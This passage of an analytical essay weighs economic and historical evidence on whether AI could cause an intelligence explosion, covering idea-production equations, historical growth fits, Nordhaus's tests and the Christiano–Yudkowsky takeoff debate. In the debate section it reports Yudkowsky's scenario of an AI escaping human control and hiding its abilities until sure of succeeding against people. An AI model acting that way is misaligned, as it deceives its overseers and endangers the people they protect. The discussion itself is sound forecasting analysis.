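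He also argues from time. It took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and only 1.8 million from there to modern humans, whereas steeply rising difficulty should have made the later step much longer. These names are arbitrary markers, as he admits, and evolution may have been pushing harder on brains in the later period. To limit that escape he uses a result from genetics. A mutation that raises an individual's expected number of offspring by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so in a population of N. With N at 100,000:

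| Advantage | Chance of spreading | Generations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 6 percent | 768 |
| 0.3 percent | 0.6 percent | about 7,700 |

At 25 years per generation, the weaker mutation needs about 190,000 years. The human brain could hardly have evolved through steps that small, so the benefit of each improvement can't have fallen much.

All of this evidence concerns reproductive benefits, which may not match gains in ability. Early humans competed with each other, and being slightly cleverer than a rival can lead to many more offspring even if it solves no new problem. Yudkowsky acknowledges this for sexual selection, where everyone tries to mate with whoever seems cleverest, and says that people should discount the evidence for this reason. An AI working out how proteins fold does not get this extra benefit from being slightly cleverer than a rival.

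To get from evolution to engineering, he also assumes that whatever blind selection could do at a steady pace should be no harder for designers who can plan ahead. For instance, evolution has almost never produced a freely turning wheel, because the half-finished versions are useless, but engineers find wheels easy to make. The assumption is reasonable, but it is a claim about how design works that the fossil evidence doesn't test.

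Chess players, unlike brains, can be compared on a standard scale, the Elo rating, on which a given gap always means the same expected result. Ratings are logarithmic, since every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. Yudkowsky reports that giving an unchanged program exponentially more computing power raises its rating only linearly, which looks like the logarithmic law when performance is measured in rating points. But if each doubling of computing power adds, say, 70 points, it also multiplies the program's odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.5. Returns therefore diminish steeply in rating points but much less steeply in odds, and neither scale is obviously the right one for judging how well a machine would improve itself.

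The chess evidence also includes better programs. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of around 2,700. About a decade later, Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 on a desktop computer, a rating high enough to score about 95 percent against Deep Blue. Yudkowsky understates the power of both machines when he compares 2.4 billion operations a second for the desktop with 11.8 billion for Deep Blue. The first figure is the clock speed of a chip with four cores, each of which can do several operations per tick, and the second leaves out the hundreds of special chess chips that did most of Deep Blue's searching. His conclusion still holds, because Rybka played much better while searching far fewer positions, which shows that machines can improve through more than added hardware. However, people wrote Rybka, so its rating shows what human programmers could do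 with chess. How much a chess program could do to improve its own successor remains unknown.

### What Yudkowsky told Phil Goetz

Yudkowsky had argued more boldly in 2008 that progress should either stall or explode if technology starts to improve the brains that produce it. In his account, evolution had worked at a steady pace and produced brains at a steady or rising rate, and human brains had then stayed the same while technology grew exponentially or faster. He thought only an exactly right law of diminishing returns would keep progress at a pace people could follow, and compared this to flying through an "extremely narrow" keyhole. He even wanted to say that observed history ruled out such a law.

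A commenter, Phil Goetz, called this the most important and controversial claim in the post. He thought it was convincing only if nothing in the whole process counteracts growth. He also argued that knowledge compounds only when it spreads into new fields, and that repeated work on one problem, such as curing cancer or making faster chips, brings logarithmic returns. An AI that keeps working on itself would be doing this kind of repeated work. Yudkowsky asked for a plausible example of something that counteracts growth, other than a law of diminishing returns "(nearly) ruled out by historical evidence already available". His own example for human economies was bureaucracy, which he didn't expect to be a problem for an AI.

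This looks inconsistent with the objection, because if the past contains no trace of the feedback loop, it is unclear how it can nearly rule out the laws that would stop one.

The two claims are consistent if one is about the loop and the other is about the research function R. The objection then rules out only the use of past economic output as evidence of the loop's strength. Yudkowsky can still use evolution and human engineering to judge how quickly improvements get harder, and work out mathematically what that implies once the loop closes. This is the best version of his position, and it is much narrower than his answer of "None" to Hanson in 1998.

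If records of brains and chess can count as evidence for an explosion, records of diminishing returns can count against one, and Yudkowsky lists one himself. He suspects that in many sciences exponentially growing investment has brought only a roughly constant amount of progress each year, which is the logarithmic pattern Goetz described. He attributes this to social factors that dilute the contributions of extra scientists, but admits that later science may simply be harder. A machine might avoid the social factors and still face the harder science. The growth curve alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

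Part of the 2008 argument had also used the wrong record. In a postscript, Yudkowsky withdrew his description of human knowledge as growing exponentially. He said material wealth had clearly grown that way, because people reinvest it in producing more. He was still willing to believe that productivity per worker had grown exponentially, but productivity is part of the economic record, which under the objection can't be used to estimate the loop.

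In "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans", Hanson criticized the argument that moderate growth is unlikely because only a narrow range of models predicts it. He imagined a company that studies many models of demand for its product and finds that nearly all of them predict either very slow or very fast growth. This result depends on which models the company chose to study, so it gives investors little reason to expect very fast growth.

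The width of the keyhole is easy to check in the simple model where the speed of research is accumulated knowledge raised to the power r. Let one unit of time be the time researchers would need to double their knowledge at their starting speed.

| Returns to research (r) | Units until research runs 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,998 |
| 0.8 | 23 |
| 1 | 6.9 |
| 1.2 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 |

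If the unit of time is a year, every r from 0.8 to 2 gives a process that lasts between 1 and 23 years, slow enough for people to follow. If the unit is an hour, the same values all give an explosion within a day. At best, the evidence from brains and chess narrows down r. It can't determine the unit, which depends on how fast the first self-improving machines work and how long their experiments take.

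## Growth models that do make predictions about the past

Brains and chess programs give only indirect evidence about r. Economists can estimate it more directly because their growth models include a research function and also describe the past century. Some of these models imply steady growth while humans do the research and explosive growth once machines do. The growth record can therefore test at least part of a model that predicts an explosion, which is the best reply to Yudkowsky's objection.

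### The idea equation

Let A be the level of technology and L the research input, for instance the number of researchers. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed an equation that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call the Jones law of motion. In slightly different notation it reads

dA/dt = d L^a A^f

The constant d only sets the units. The exponent a measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress at a given moment. If a is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and if a is below 1, the rate less than doubles because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent f measures how existing technology affects further progress. It is positive if earlier ideas help with later ones and negative if the main effect is that the easy ideas have already been found.

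Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology, g_A = d L^a A^(f − 1). If f is below 1, the last factor shrinks as technology advances, so a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower percentage growth. Growth stays steady only if research input rises just fast enough to compensate. If g_L is the growth rate of L, this requires a g_L = (1 − f) g_A, or

g_A = a g_L / (1 − f)

The returns to research are therefore

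r = a / (1 − f) = g_A / g_L

If research input grows by 4 percent a year and technology by 2 percent, r is 0.5. We can calculate this without knowing a and f separately.

So far L has grown for reasons outside the equation. If better technology instead produces more research input, with L proportional to A^m, the growth rate is proportional to A^(am + f − 1). It rises with A exactly when am is greater than 1 − f, that is, when m times r is greater than 1. In the simplest closed loop, L grows in proportion to A, so m is 1 and growth accelerates exactly when r exceeds 1. With a at 1, every doubling of technology raises the growth rate by 41 percent if r is 2 and halves it if r is 0.5.

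The same equation can thus produce a steady century or an explosion, depending on where the research input comes from.

### How the loop through population broke

Davidson uses this idea to explain why growth accelerated for thousands of years and then stopped accelerating. For most of history, better technology meant more food, more food meant more people, and more people had more ideas. This changed in the richest countries around 1880, when people began to have fewer children as they became richer, so more output no longer led to more people. The number of researchers kept growing, but no longer because of better technology, and economic growth settled at a steady rate.

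The strength of the old loop depended on land's share of production, s. With technology A and a population P on a fixed amount of land, output is A × P^(1 − s). If income per person stays at subsistence level, P is proportional to A^(1/s). With s at one third, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports 3 percent more people, so m is 3 and growth accelerates if r is above one third.

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists three things this kind of model implies about the past. Growth should accelerate while technology limits population. It should stop accelerating in the twentieth century, as population growth slows. Long-run economic growth should never be far above the fastest population growth, which suggests a ceiling of around 3 percent a year. All three fit the record, but as with the steady 2 percent, economists already knew most of these facts when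 they built the models.

The model makes a testable forecast that technology will advance more slowly when growth in research effort slows. Research effort has grown faster than the population because a rising share of people and money has gone into research, and that share can't rise forever. If r is 0.3 and the number of researchers eventually grows by only 1 percent a year, the model predicts that technology will advance by 0.3 percent a year. Davidson considers this kind of stagnation highly plausible.

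If AI systems instead replaced human researchers and workers, ideas would raise output, output would pay for more AI systems, and these would produce more ideas. Davidson argues that because the old loop accelerated growth, people should by default expect the new one to do so too. The equation supports this only if m times r is above 1 for the new loop, where m no longer depends on how many people farmland can feed.

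### Fits to thousands of years of growth

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer tested the population loop on estimates of world population going back a million years. In the simplest version of his model, technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of people (a and f are both 1). The population growth rate should then also be proportional to population, and his figures roughly followed this pattern until the past century or two.

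In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) fitted a similar curve to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. The series starts at 1.6 billion dollars a year, which is 4 million people living on 400 dollars each in 1990 prices, and ends at 73.6 trillion. Roodman added random shocks to the equation, so that a plague or an early invention changes the path of output from then on. He hoped this would make infinite output possible but not inevitable.

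It made little difference. When he ran the fitted model 10,000 times from 10,000 BC, actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated paths. In half the simulations, output reached infinity by 1527. When the simulations start from actual output in 2019, the median date for reaching infinity is 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance of never reaching it is negligible. Davidson quotes this median date.

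Roodman then ran a harder test. For each date in the later part of the series, he fitted the model only to earlier data and checked at what percentile of the model's predictions the next observation fell. If the model were right, the 14 percentiles should have been spread evenly between 0 and 100. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the next two observations, for 1870 and 1913, were also above the 90th. Under the model, the chance that any three given dates would all be above the 90th is one in a thousand. All four observations since 1990 were at low percentiles, because recent growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier record implies.

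The model therefore does worst on the period with the best data. Without the random shocks, its curve puts world output at 500 trillion dollars in 2037. Reaching that from the 2019 level would require average growth of 11 percent a year, and the world economy has been growing by about 3 percent. A break in the population loop would explain the shortfall, but Roodman's single equation doesn't include one. He concludes that the human economy tends towards instability, and he takes the model's infinite values as a sign that it stops being accurate at some point before it reaches them.

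Roodman also shows why economists' standard models don't explode. In Robert Solow's model of the 1950s, people reinvest part of what they produce in machines and skills, but technology and the number of workers grow at rates set outside the model. Roodman instead let output increase all of these inputs. In his example, each input starts at 1, as does output. If people invest enough to double every input, including technology, output rises to 4. Reinvesting at the same rate triples the inputs in the next generation and raises output to 36, and the generation after that reaches 1,764. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the explosion turned into a collapse.

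Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, doubted that the early data can support any such curve. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. He also looked at archaeological estimates that economists had not used, and found that the best-grounded data were, if anything, slightly at odds with Kremer's pattern. He thought a one-off change explained the clear rise in growth around the Industrial Revolution at least as well as a ten-thousand-year acceleration reaching its last stretch, a view close to Hanson's growth modes.

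The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended continuous acceleration in a long reply, but agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too uncertain to use. Kremer's series of world population estimates shows why. The estimates are 4 million for 10,000 BC, 170 million for AD 1 and 425 million for 1500.

| Population in AD 1 | Doubling time before AD 1 | Doubling time from AD 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
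| 170 million | 1,850 years | 1,130 years |
| 255 million (half as many again) | 1,670 years | 2,040 years |

A 50 percent error in one ancient population estimate would turn the acceleration into a slowdown. Christiano replied that dropping that period also removes one of the main pieces of evidence against continuous acceleration, since growth then was slower than that theory predicts. He added that growth did speed up continuously after 1500, where the data are better, and that a model with three separate growth rates should fit better simply because it has more adjustable parameters.

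Garfinkel mostly tests whether the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, but an explosion can happen with a weaker relationship. If the growth rate is proportional to output raised to a power B, output becomes infinite at a finite date for any B above zero. Fitted to world output since 10,000 BC, B is about 0.55, so an economy ten times as large grows about 3.5 times as fast. Evidence against B = 1, the case Garfinkel mostly tests, is therefore not evidence against acceleration, although data too poor to show whether B is 1 are unlikely to show whether growth accelerates at all.

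Garfinkel also reports a more damaging finding, that Kremer's model may no longer predict accelerating growth if one of its main parameters comes from recent data. The land calculation above shows how this can happen. With land's share at one third, r has to exceed 0.33 for growth to accelerate, and estimates for the modern American economy are around 0.3. With those figures, the model predicts that growth before 1880 slowed slightly as technology advanced. With a land share of one quarter, it would predict acceleration again, so the result depends on small differences between two numbers that nobody knows well.

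In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, who had prompted Davidson's report, argues that the overall case for explosive growth would only become "some amount weaker" if better data ruled out the long acceleration. Most growth models would still predict explosive growth after full automation, he argues, because that follows from their equations. He also points out that a history of separate growth modes is compatible with another jump in growth.

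Karnofsky is right that bad data on ancient populations can't refute an equation. But the long acceleration is the only direct evidence that a feedback loop through ideas has sped up a whole economy. Without that evidence, the case for an intelligence explosion depends on values of r from a century when the feedback loop was broken, and on assumptions about what AI would change. This weakens the case considerably for anyone who believed it mainly because of the historical curve, but only a little for those who already trusted the equations.

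The period that experts consider can also affect what they predict. Davidson cites a survey in which economists expected output per person to grow by 2.1 percent a year up to 2100, and all of them put the chance of more than 5 percent at one in ten or less. They had been shown growth rates for 1900 to 2000 but nothing about earlier centuries or about AI. Over the longer period, growth of world output passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BC, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. If that pattern continued, growth would reach 30 percent a year within a few decades.

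### What the past century gives for r

The data for the past century are much better. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured both research effort and its results. For the American economy as a whole, they measured technology by total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour and capital used to produce it. To measure research effort, they divided spending on research, software and other intellectual property by the earnings of college-educated men, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

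Research effort in this sense has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, or by 4.3 percent a year, while productivity growth averaged about 1.5 percent a year and was lower at the end than at the start. Research productivity, meaning productivity growth per researcher, therefore fell by a factor of 41. Bloom and colleagues count a constant percentage improvement as a constant flow of ideas, and acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways have been a more accurate title for their paper.

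Their version of the idea equation sets a to 1 and writes β for 1 − f, so r is 1/β. They estimate β by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity (about 5 percent) by the growth of technology (1.5 percent). This gives a β of 3.4 and an r of 0.29. Dividing the growth of technology by the growth of research effort (4.3 percent) instead gives an r of 0.35. The two values of r would be equal if growth had been perfectly steady, but it slowed. Erdil and Besiroglu take an r of 0.32 from the version of the paper published in 2020.

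The estimates for chips are very different, with β at 0.2 and r at about 5. Transistor density grew by about 35 percent a year from 1971 to 2014, following Moore's law, while research effort at about forty chip companies and equipment makers rose 18-fold, or by 6.8 percent a year.

| Case | β | r |
|---|---|---|
| American economy, 1930–2015 | 3.4 | 0.29 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 |
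| Wheat yields, 1969–2009 | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| Listed companies, by sales | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Listed companies, by market value | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Chips, 1971–2014 | 0.2 | 5 |

In the simplest closed loop, with m at 1, progress would fade out if r were that of the whole economy and explode if it were that of chips. The r for chips stays above 1 under every measure of research effort that Bloom and colleagues tried. It is 7.3 if they count only research related to semiconductors, as judged by each company's patents, and 2.6 if they count only Intel's research. (Intel had 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971, so the growth in its spending overstates the industry's.) If chip density doubled only every 33 months, as Burg and Ausubel found for most of the period, r is still about 3.7.

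These measurements exclude the many growth models that assume constant research productivity, which means that f is 1 and r is infinite. In these models, a 23-fold increase in research should have made productivity grow 23 times as fast, but it did not. A closed loop explodes more easily in these models than in the other usual growth models.

The exact values of r are less certain. Erdil and colleagues say that dividing one growth rate by the other works well when both are steady but can mislead when a is small. Researchers also have to decide whose work counts as input. For chess programs, it could be the few people working on the best engines or everyone working on game-playing software, and in a young field the narrow group can grow much faster than the broad one. Measures of technology are uncertain too. In one estimate, Chinese productivity grew by 3.6 percent a year between 1978 and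 2004, while in another it barely grew, mainly because the two use different figures for output.

Erdil and colleagues also propose a basic test for any measure of research input. A model using the measure should fit the data on technology significantly better than one in which research input has no effect (a = 0). They report that often no available measure passes. In those cases the data can't show that the idea equation is right, and any estimate of r assumes that it is.

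### Why falling research productivity does not settle the matter

Thorstad uses the same findings against the singularity hypothesis. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from more than forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad cites the 18-fold fall in research productivity for chips as a sign that machine intelligence will follow the same pattern. He argues that even a slow decline becomes very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

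Research productivity falls in the idea equation whenever f is below 1, so a fall is compatible with an r of 0.3 or 5. Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the whole economy, but only because chips improved much more. Each doubling of technology cut research productivity by 13 percent in chips and by about 90 percent in the whole economy.

The compounding Thorstad describes also applies to the research input. If a closed loop with m at 1 improves technology a thousandfold, research input also rises by a factor of 1,000. With the β for chips, research productivity falls by a factor of 4, so progress is 250 times as fast as at the start. With the β for the whole economy, research productivity falls by a factor of 16 billion, and progress almost stops. Thorstad's argument therefore works with the β for the whole economy but fails with the β for chips, which is the one that applies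 to his example.

He could answer that r might fall later, as chips approach physical limits. That is a fair worry, although the figure of 5 already covers a three-million-fold increase in density. A bigger problem with the figure is that Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by how many people the money could hire, so they don't count how much faster chip designers' computers have become since 1971. Erdil and colleagues list better equipment among the inputs that such measures leave out. The true β is therefore 0.2 + e, where e is the effect of computing power on chip progress that Yudkowsky and the former Intel employee disagreed about. If e is 0.5, r falls from 5 to 1.4, and if e is above 0.8, r is below 1.

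Thorstad also claims that easy discoveries run out because of the problems themselves, not because of who works on them, so machines can't escape this. If so, the research function stays the same when machines take over, and measurements from the human era still apply to it, which helps the economists more than it helps Thorstad. Yudkowsky also assumes an unchanged function when he writes R(y).

### How capital lowers the threshold

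An r of 0.3 doesn't rule out an explosion in the economy as a whole, because better technology also raises the output available to build more machines. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a fully automated economy in which output is A × K^b, where K is all capital, including the computers that replace human workers. If b is 1, doubling capital doubles output. A lower b accounts for land, energy and other inputs that people can't easily increase.

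Suppose output grows at a steady rate g and people invest fixed shares of it in capital and research. Capital and research input then also grow at g, and technology grows at r × g. Output's growth rate equals technology's growth rate plus b times capital's, or (r + b) × g. If r + b is greater than 1, this rate is higher than g, so growth can't stay steady and accelerates. If r + b is less than 1, growth fades over time.

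With an r of 0.32, growth accelerates if b is above 0.68. That is, r has to exceed the combined share of the inputs that don't grow with output. The same condition applied in the farming example, where land was the input that didn't grow.

| Period | Input that does not grow with output | Share of that input | Growth if r is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | Land | About a third | Close to the threshold |
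| Past century | Human labour | About 70 percent | No acceleration |
| After full automation | Land, energy and similar limits | Unknown | Accelerates if the share is below 30 percent |

The past century's steady growth is therefore what the model implies for an economy that depends on human labour. It isn't evidence that an automated economy would also grow steadily. We can estimate r from the growth record, but the rest of the prediction depends on how much of production would still rely on inputs that machines can't multiply, and we can't observe that in any past economy. Erdil and Besiroglu think widespread automation followed by explosive growth is about as likely as not by the end of the century, but warn that such growth is outside the range in which anyone has tested the models.

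### More researchers or better minds

These models answer part of Yudkowsky's objection. Given the idea equation, past growth determines a parameter on which an explosion depends, and it has ruled out some values. But that parameter is part of the research function, and the strength of the closed loop also depends on m, the percentage by which effective research input grows when technology improves by one percent. Nothing in the historical record corresponds to m for self-improving machines.

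The models avoid this problem as Hanson did, by treating L as a single quantity that rises when researchers become more numerous, faster or better. Almost all of the increase in L over the past century came from growth in the number of researchers.

Speed is the easiest difference to calculate. Making all researchers twice as fast should double progress if their experiments speed up too. For speed, 1 therefore replaces a, and the returns are r/a. The growth record gives only the ratio r, not a. Bloom and colleagues say there is no consensus on a, and try three quarters as an alternative to 1.

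| Value of a for extra researchers | Returns to extra speed if r is 0.29 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 |
| 0.75 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 |
| 0.25 | 1.16 |

The last value puts even the whole economy above 1. That value would require a lot of duplicated work, but Erdil and colleagues cite a review of many studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers. So Yudkowsky's complaint that extra people can't replace extra speed matters, though for most plausible values of a it doesn't change the conclusion for the whole economy.

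Better minds are harder to account for. Thorstad counts any advantages machines have in intelligence or memory as research input, which is consistent, but nobody knows how much input those advantages are worth. Without help from capital, growth would accelerate only if one percent better technology were worth more than 3.3 percent extra research input when r is 0.3, or more than 0.2 percent when r is 5. Thorstad gives a reason to expect little extra input from better technology: performance in Go, protein folding and weather prediction, like chess ratings, rises linearly with exponentially more computing power. Yudkowsky expects a lot, because he thinks a better mind finds ideas that any number of ordinary minds would miss. Neither view can be tested against the growth of American output since 1900.

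As in Hanson's economy of emulated workers, the explosion in these models does not require better minds. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case in which technology stands still and companies only build more AI workers, each as productive as an average American. At 2023 computing prices, and on a common estimate of how much computation a brain performs, one such worker would cost about 15,000 dollars. Output would then grow by more than 30 percent a year if people saved at least 20 percent of their income, as they already do in many countries.

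## What output should look like before an explosion

Even if an AI worker can be built for $15,000, an economy has to build a great many before total output changes much. Suppose AI accounts for 1 percent of world output, and that AI output doubles every year while all other output grows by 3 percent a year.

| Year | AI output | All other output | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | |
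| 1 | 2 | 102 | 4 percent |
| 2 | 4 | 105 | 5 percent |
| 3 | 8 | 108 | 7 percent |
| 4 | 16 | 111 | 10 percent |
| 5 | 32 | 115 | 15 percent |
| 6 | 64 | 118 | 24 percent |
| 7 | 128 | 122 | 37 percent |

In this example, AI output grows at a constant rate, and total growth rises only because AI becomes a larger share of total output. Anyone reading the statistics would have several years' notice. If AI output doubled every month instead, total output would grow about 4 percent one year and rise 42-fold the next. Both cases are compatible with a century of steady 2 percent growth in income per person, but they differ in how fast AI output is growing by the time it noticeably affects total growth.

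### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of such a change in American data. He defines the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 percent a year. In his model, this happens because capital replaces labour. Firms produce with labour and "information capital" (computers, software and the like), which improves very quickly.

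The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far firms switch between inputs when relative costs change. If the elasticity is 1.25, a 1 percent fall in the cost of capital relative to labour leads firms to use 1.25 percent more capital per worker, so capital's share of their costs rises even though it has become cheaper. If the elasticity is below 1, that share falls as capital gets cheaper, and better computers eventually make no difference to growth. Nordhaus explains that this is because the economy "does not run on bits alone".

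With a constant number of workers, output grows at

S × (growth in the quantity of capital + growth in its quality),

where S is capital's share of income. Suppose quality improves by 10 percent a year and the quantity of capital grows as fast as output. Growth is then 5 percent if S is one third and 10 percent if S is one half. An elasticity above 1 pushes S towards 1, and growth rises without limit. Output never becomes infinite at a finite date, though, so this is not hyperbolic growth.

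Nordhaus simulated the model with an elasticity of 1.25 and quality improving by 10 percent a year. Growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years, passing 20 percent when capital's share reaches about 80 percent. It takes so long because the elasticity is only slightly above 1. For capital's share to rise from one third to 80 percent, quality-adjusted capital has to grow about 33,000-fold. With an elasticity of 2, a 64-fold increase would be enough.

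He derived six tests from the model:

| What should happen before a singularity | American data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity between capital and labour is above 1 | Earlier studies and recent data put it near 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | 1890–2014: it peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0 percent a year after 2000 | Failed |
| Capital's share of income rises | 1948–2015: up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Passed |
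| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | Since 1960: capital fell slowly relative to output | Failed |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | 1960–2012: rising, though the share of computers themselves fell recently | Passed |
| Productivity speeds up in industries that use information technology, even if official figures miss the improvement in the technology itself | Up to 2014: no broad speed-up | Failed |

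He also checked whether consumers spend a growing share of their money on goods that are quickly getting cheaper. Across 89 kinds of spending since 1929, that share has fallen slightly, which slows growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

For the two tests that passed, Nordhaus extended the trends in a straight line. Capital's share would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital would take more than a century to become dominant. He concluded that 20 percent growth was at least a century away. But 2100 is only 85 years after his last data, and his summary table rounds this up to 100. A straight line also omits the acceleration that the model predicts, so if the model is right, the projected dates are too late. Nordhaus calls the projection "clearly a primitive exercise", but the published version, Nordhaus (2021), still presents the tests as a source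 of early warnings.

The tests suit an explosion in which machines take over work throughout the economy over decades, because wages, profits and investment would shift along the way. They are much less suited to an explosion driven by research. Nordhaus distinguishes his mechanism from growth through the production of ideas, and Hanson points out in his blog post *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates in Nordhaus's model although the rate of innovation never changes. Hanson thought the paper set a good standard and asked whether anyone had a simple model that fitted the data better, but added that the model was "far from the only possible economic model of a singularity". If AI systems began speeding up their own development inside a few companies, only the productivity tests would detect this, and only after the results had spread to other industries.

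The elasticity could also change abruptly. Nordhaus observes that labour productivity doubles when an aircraft needs one pilot instead of two, but becomes infinite when it needs none. Data from years when every aircraft carries a pilot can show how well instruments replace the second pilot, but little about what happens when they can replace the only remaining one. His tests therefore have the same weakness as other growth data, which is that they predate the most important substitution.

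A participant in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* accepted the results as evidence against a singularity soon, and put the chance of one by 2100 below 50 percent based on economic arguments of this kind alone. They also thought Nordhaus used a fairly small amount of short-term data and a very opinionated model of technological change. That assessment seems about right. The failed tests make it less likely that a slow, economy-wide takeover was under way by 2015, but they hardly affect the probability that a fast one will start later.

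### A four-year doubling or none

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much warning to expect. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano predicted that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of 19 percent a year. The world economy currently grows about 3 percent a year, which doubles output in around 25 years.

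Christiano's prediction is compatible with an explosion and rules out only a very abrupt one. If the growth rate is proportional to output raised to a power B, each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. If B is 2, each doubling takes a quarter as long, so a one-year doubling immediately follows a four-year doubling, which just satisfies Christiano's condition. Any smaller B, including the 0.55 that fits world output since 10,000 BC, leaves time between the two. If B is 1, growth passes 8 percent a year about twelve years before modeled output becomes infinite, and 20 percent five years before.

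Yudkowsky expected no such warning. In his commentary on the essay, published with their later chat as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he wrote that on his main scenario "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". Christiano corrected the 5 percent to 3 or 4. Yudkowsky was happy to argue that no four-year doubling of output would come before a one-year doubling, if an AI taking the solar system apart counts as a one-year doubling.

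Yudkowsky argued that people can design a vaccine in a day, and that almost all the remaining time goes on getting permission to sell it. Regulation and slow adoption would similarly keep useful AI out of the output figures, but an AI that had escaped human control would not wait for permission. He also thought a system planning to act against people would hide its abilities until it was sure of succeeding. Finally, he thought some designs cross a threshold, as the first working aeroplane did, and that such designs often come from small projects outside the areas that attract most of the investment.

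Christiano answered that earlier systems could do nearly as well whatever the decisive system can do. If one system can improve itself beyond human control in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month some years before, and so would have done it first. He also argued that AI should overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, at which point its ability would double in closer to a year than ten seconds. He thought small projects make large jumps mainly where little money has been spent, and he expected AI research to attract trillions of dollars.

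The argument about timing is Christiano's best, because it explains why the slow version of the opening example is more likely than the monthly one. But it depends on people using the early systems. Christiano acknowledged that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused for years to let AI speed up AI research and then changed their minds. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance overall.

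Yudkowsky's favourite comparison was again the nuclear pile, whose behaviour changes completely between a k of 0.999 and a k of 1.001. Alexander found the comparison confusing because he saw nothing in AI that corresponds to neutrons dying out. The comparison does help explain what output can measure. The neutron counts in Chicago rose for weeks as the pile grew, so Fermi had plenty of warning. But the pile produced about half a watt on the day it became self-sustaining, too little for anyone watching the American electricity supply to notice. If Yudkowsky is right, world output is like the electricity supply. It measures what an economy has adopted and paid for, which may have little to do with how close a research project is to an intelligence explosion.

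Events since the 2008 debate favour some of the assumptions behind gradual growth. Hanson expected AI designs to converge and improvements to pass from one project to another, so that growth would be spread widely. Yudkowsky expected designs to remain so different that each AI's improvements would stay with it, and guessed that a desktop computer of the time could run a mind of roughly human ability. Since then, most of the field has adopted one kind of neural network, improvements have spread quickly, and progress has come to depend on enormous amounts of computing power. Companies have to build and pay for that computing power, so more of the process appears in economic statistics, and an explosion confined to a basement is less plausible. A threshold remains possible, because a company with a large data centre could still cross one before its products had changed the economy.

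### What the figures would do to each view

Suppose somebody gives 40 percent to no explosion in the next 30 years, 40 percent to a gradual one and 20 percent to a sudden one. There are two possible observations over the coming decade. Either the world economy grows by about 3 percent every year, or it grows by 8 percent in one year without having shrunk just before. (The second condition matters. World output fell by about 3 percent in 2020 and rose by about 6 percent in 2021, and Yudkowsky said he would not count a recovery from a pandemic.)

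Without an explosion, the probability of ordinary growth over the first ten years might be 0.9. A sudden explosion that is equally likely to start in any of the 30 years has a two-in-three chance of starting after the first ten. Until it starts, growth should look as it would without an explosion, so the probability of ordinary growth over those ten years is 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. A gradual explosion should often be visible by then, so the probability in that case might be 0.4.

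Reasonable probabilities for a year of 8 percent growth might be 0.01 if no explosion is coming, 0.03 if a sudden one is, and 0.3 if a gradual one is. The probability is slightly higher for a sudden explosion than for none because Yudkowsky said his model did not rule out 10 percent growth from weaker AI.

| View | Starting confidence | After a decade of 3 percent growth | After a year of 8 percent growth |
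|---|---|---|---|
| No explosion | 40 percent | 56 percent | 3 percent |
| Sudden explosion | 20 percent | 19 percent | 5 percent |
| Gradual explosion | 40 percent | 25 percent | 92 percent |

The ordinary decade lowers the gradual view by 15 points and the sudden view by only one. The one-point drop occurs because the explosion has not happened, and it has nothing to do with the rate of growth.

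If supporters of the sudden view leave the date completely open, an ordinary decade doesn't count against it. Such a decade then has a probability of 0.9 with or without a sudden explosion, so the likelihood ratio between the sudden view and the view that there will be no explosion is still 1. Confidence in the sudden view rises from 20 to 26 percent only because an ordinary decade is less likely under the gradual view.

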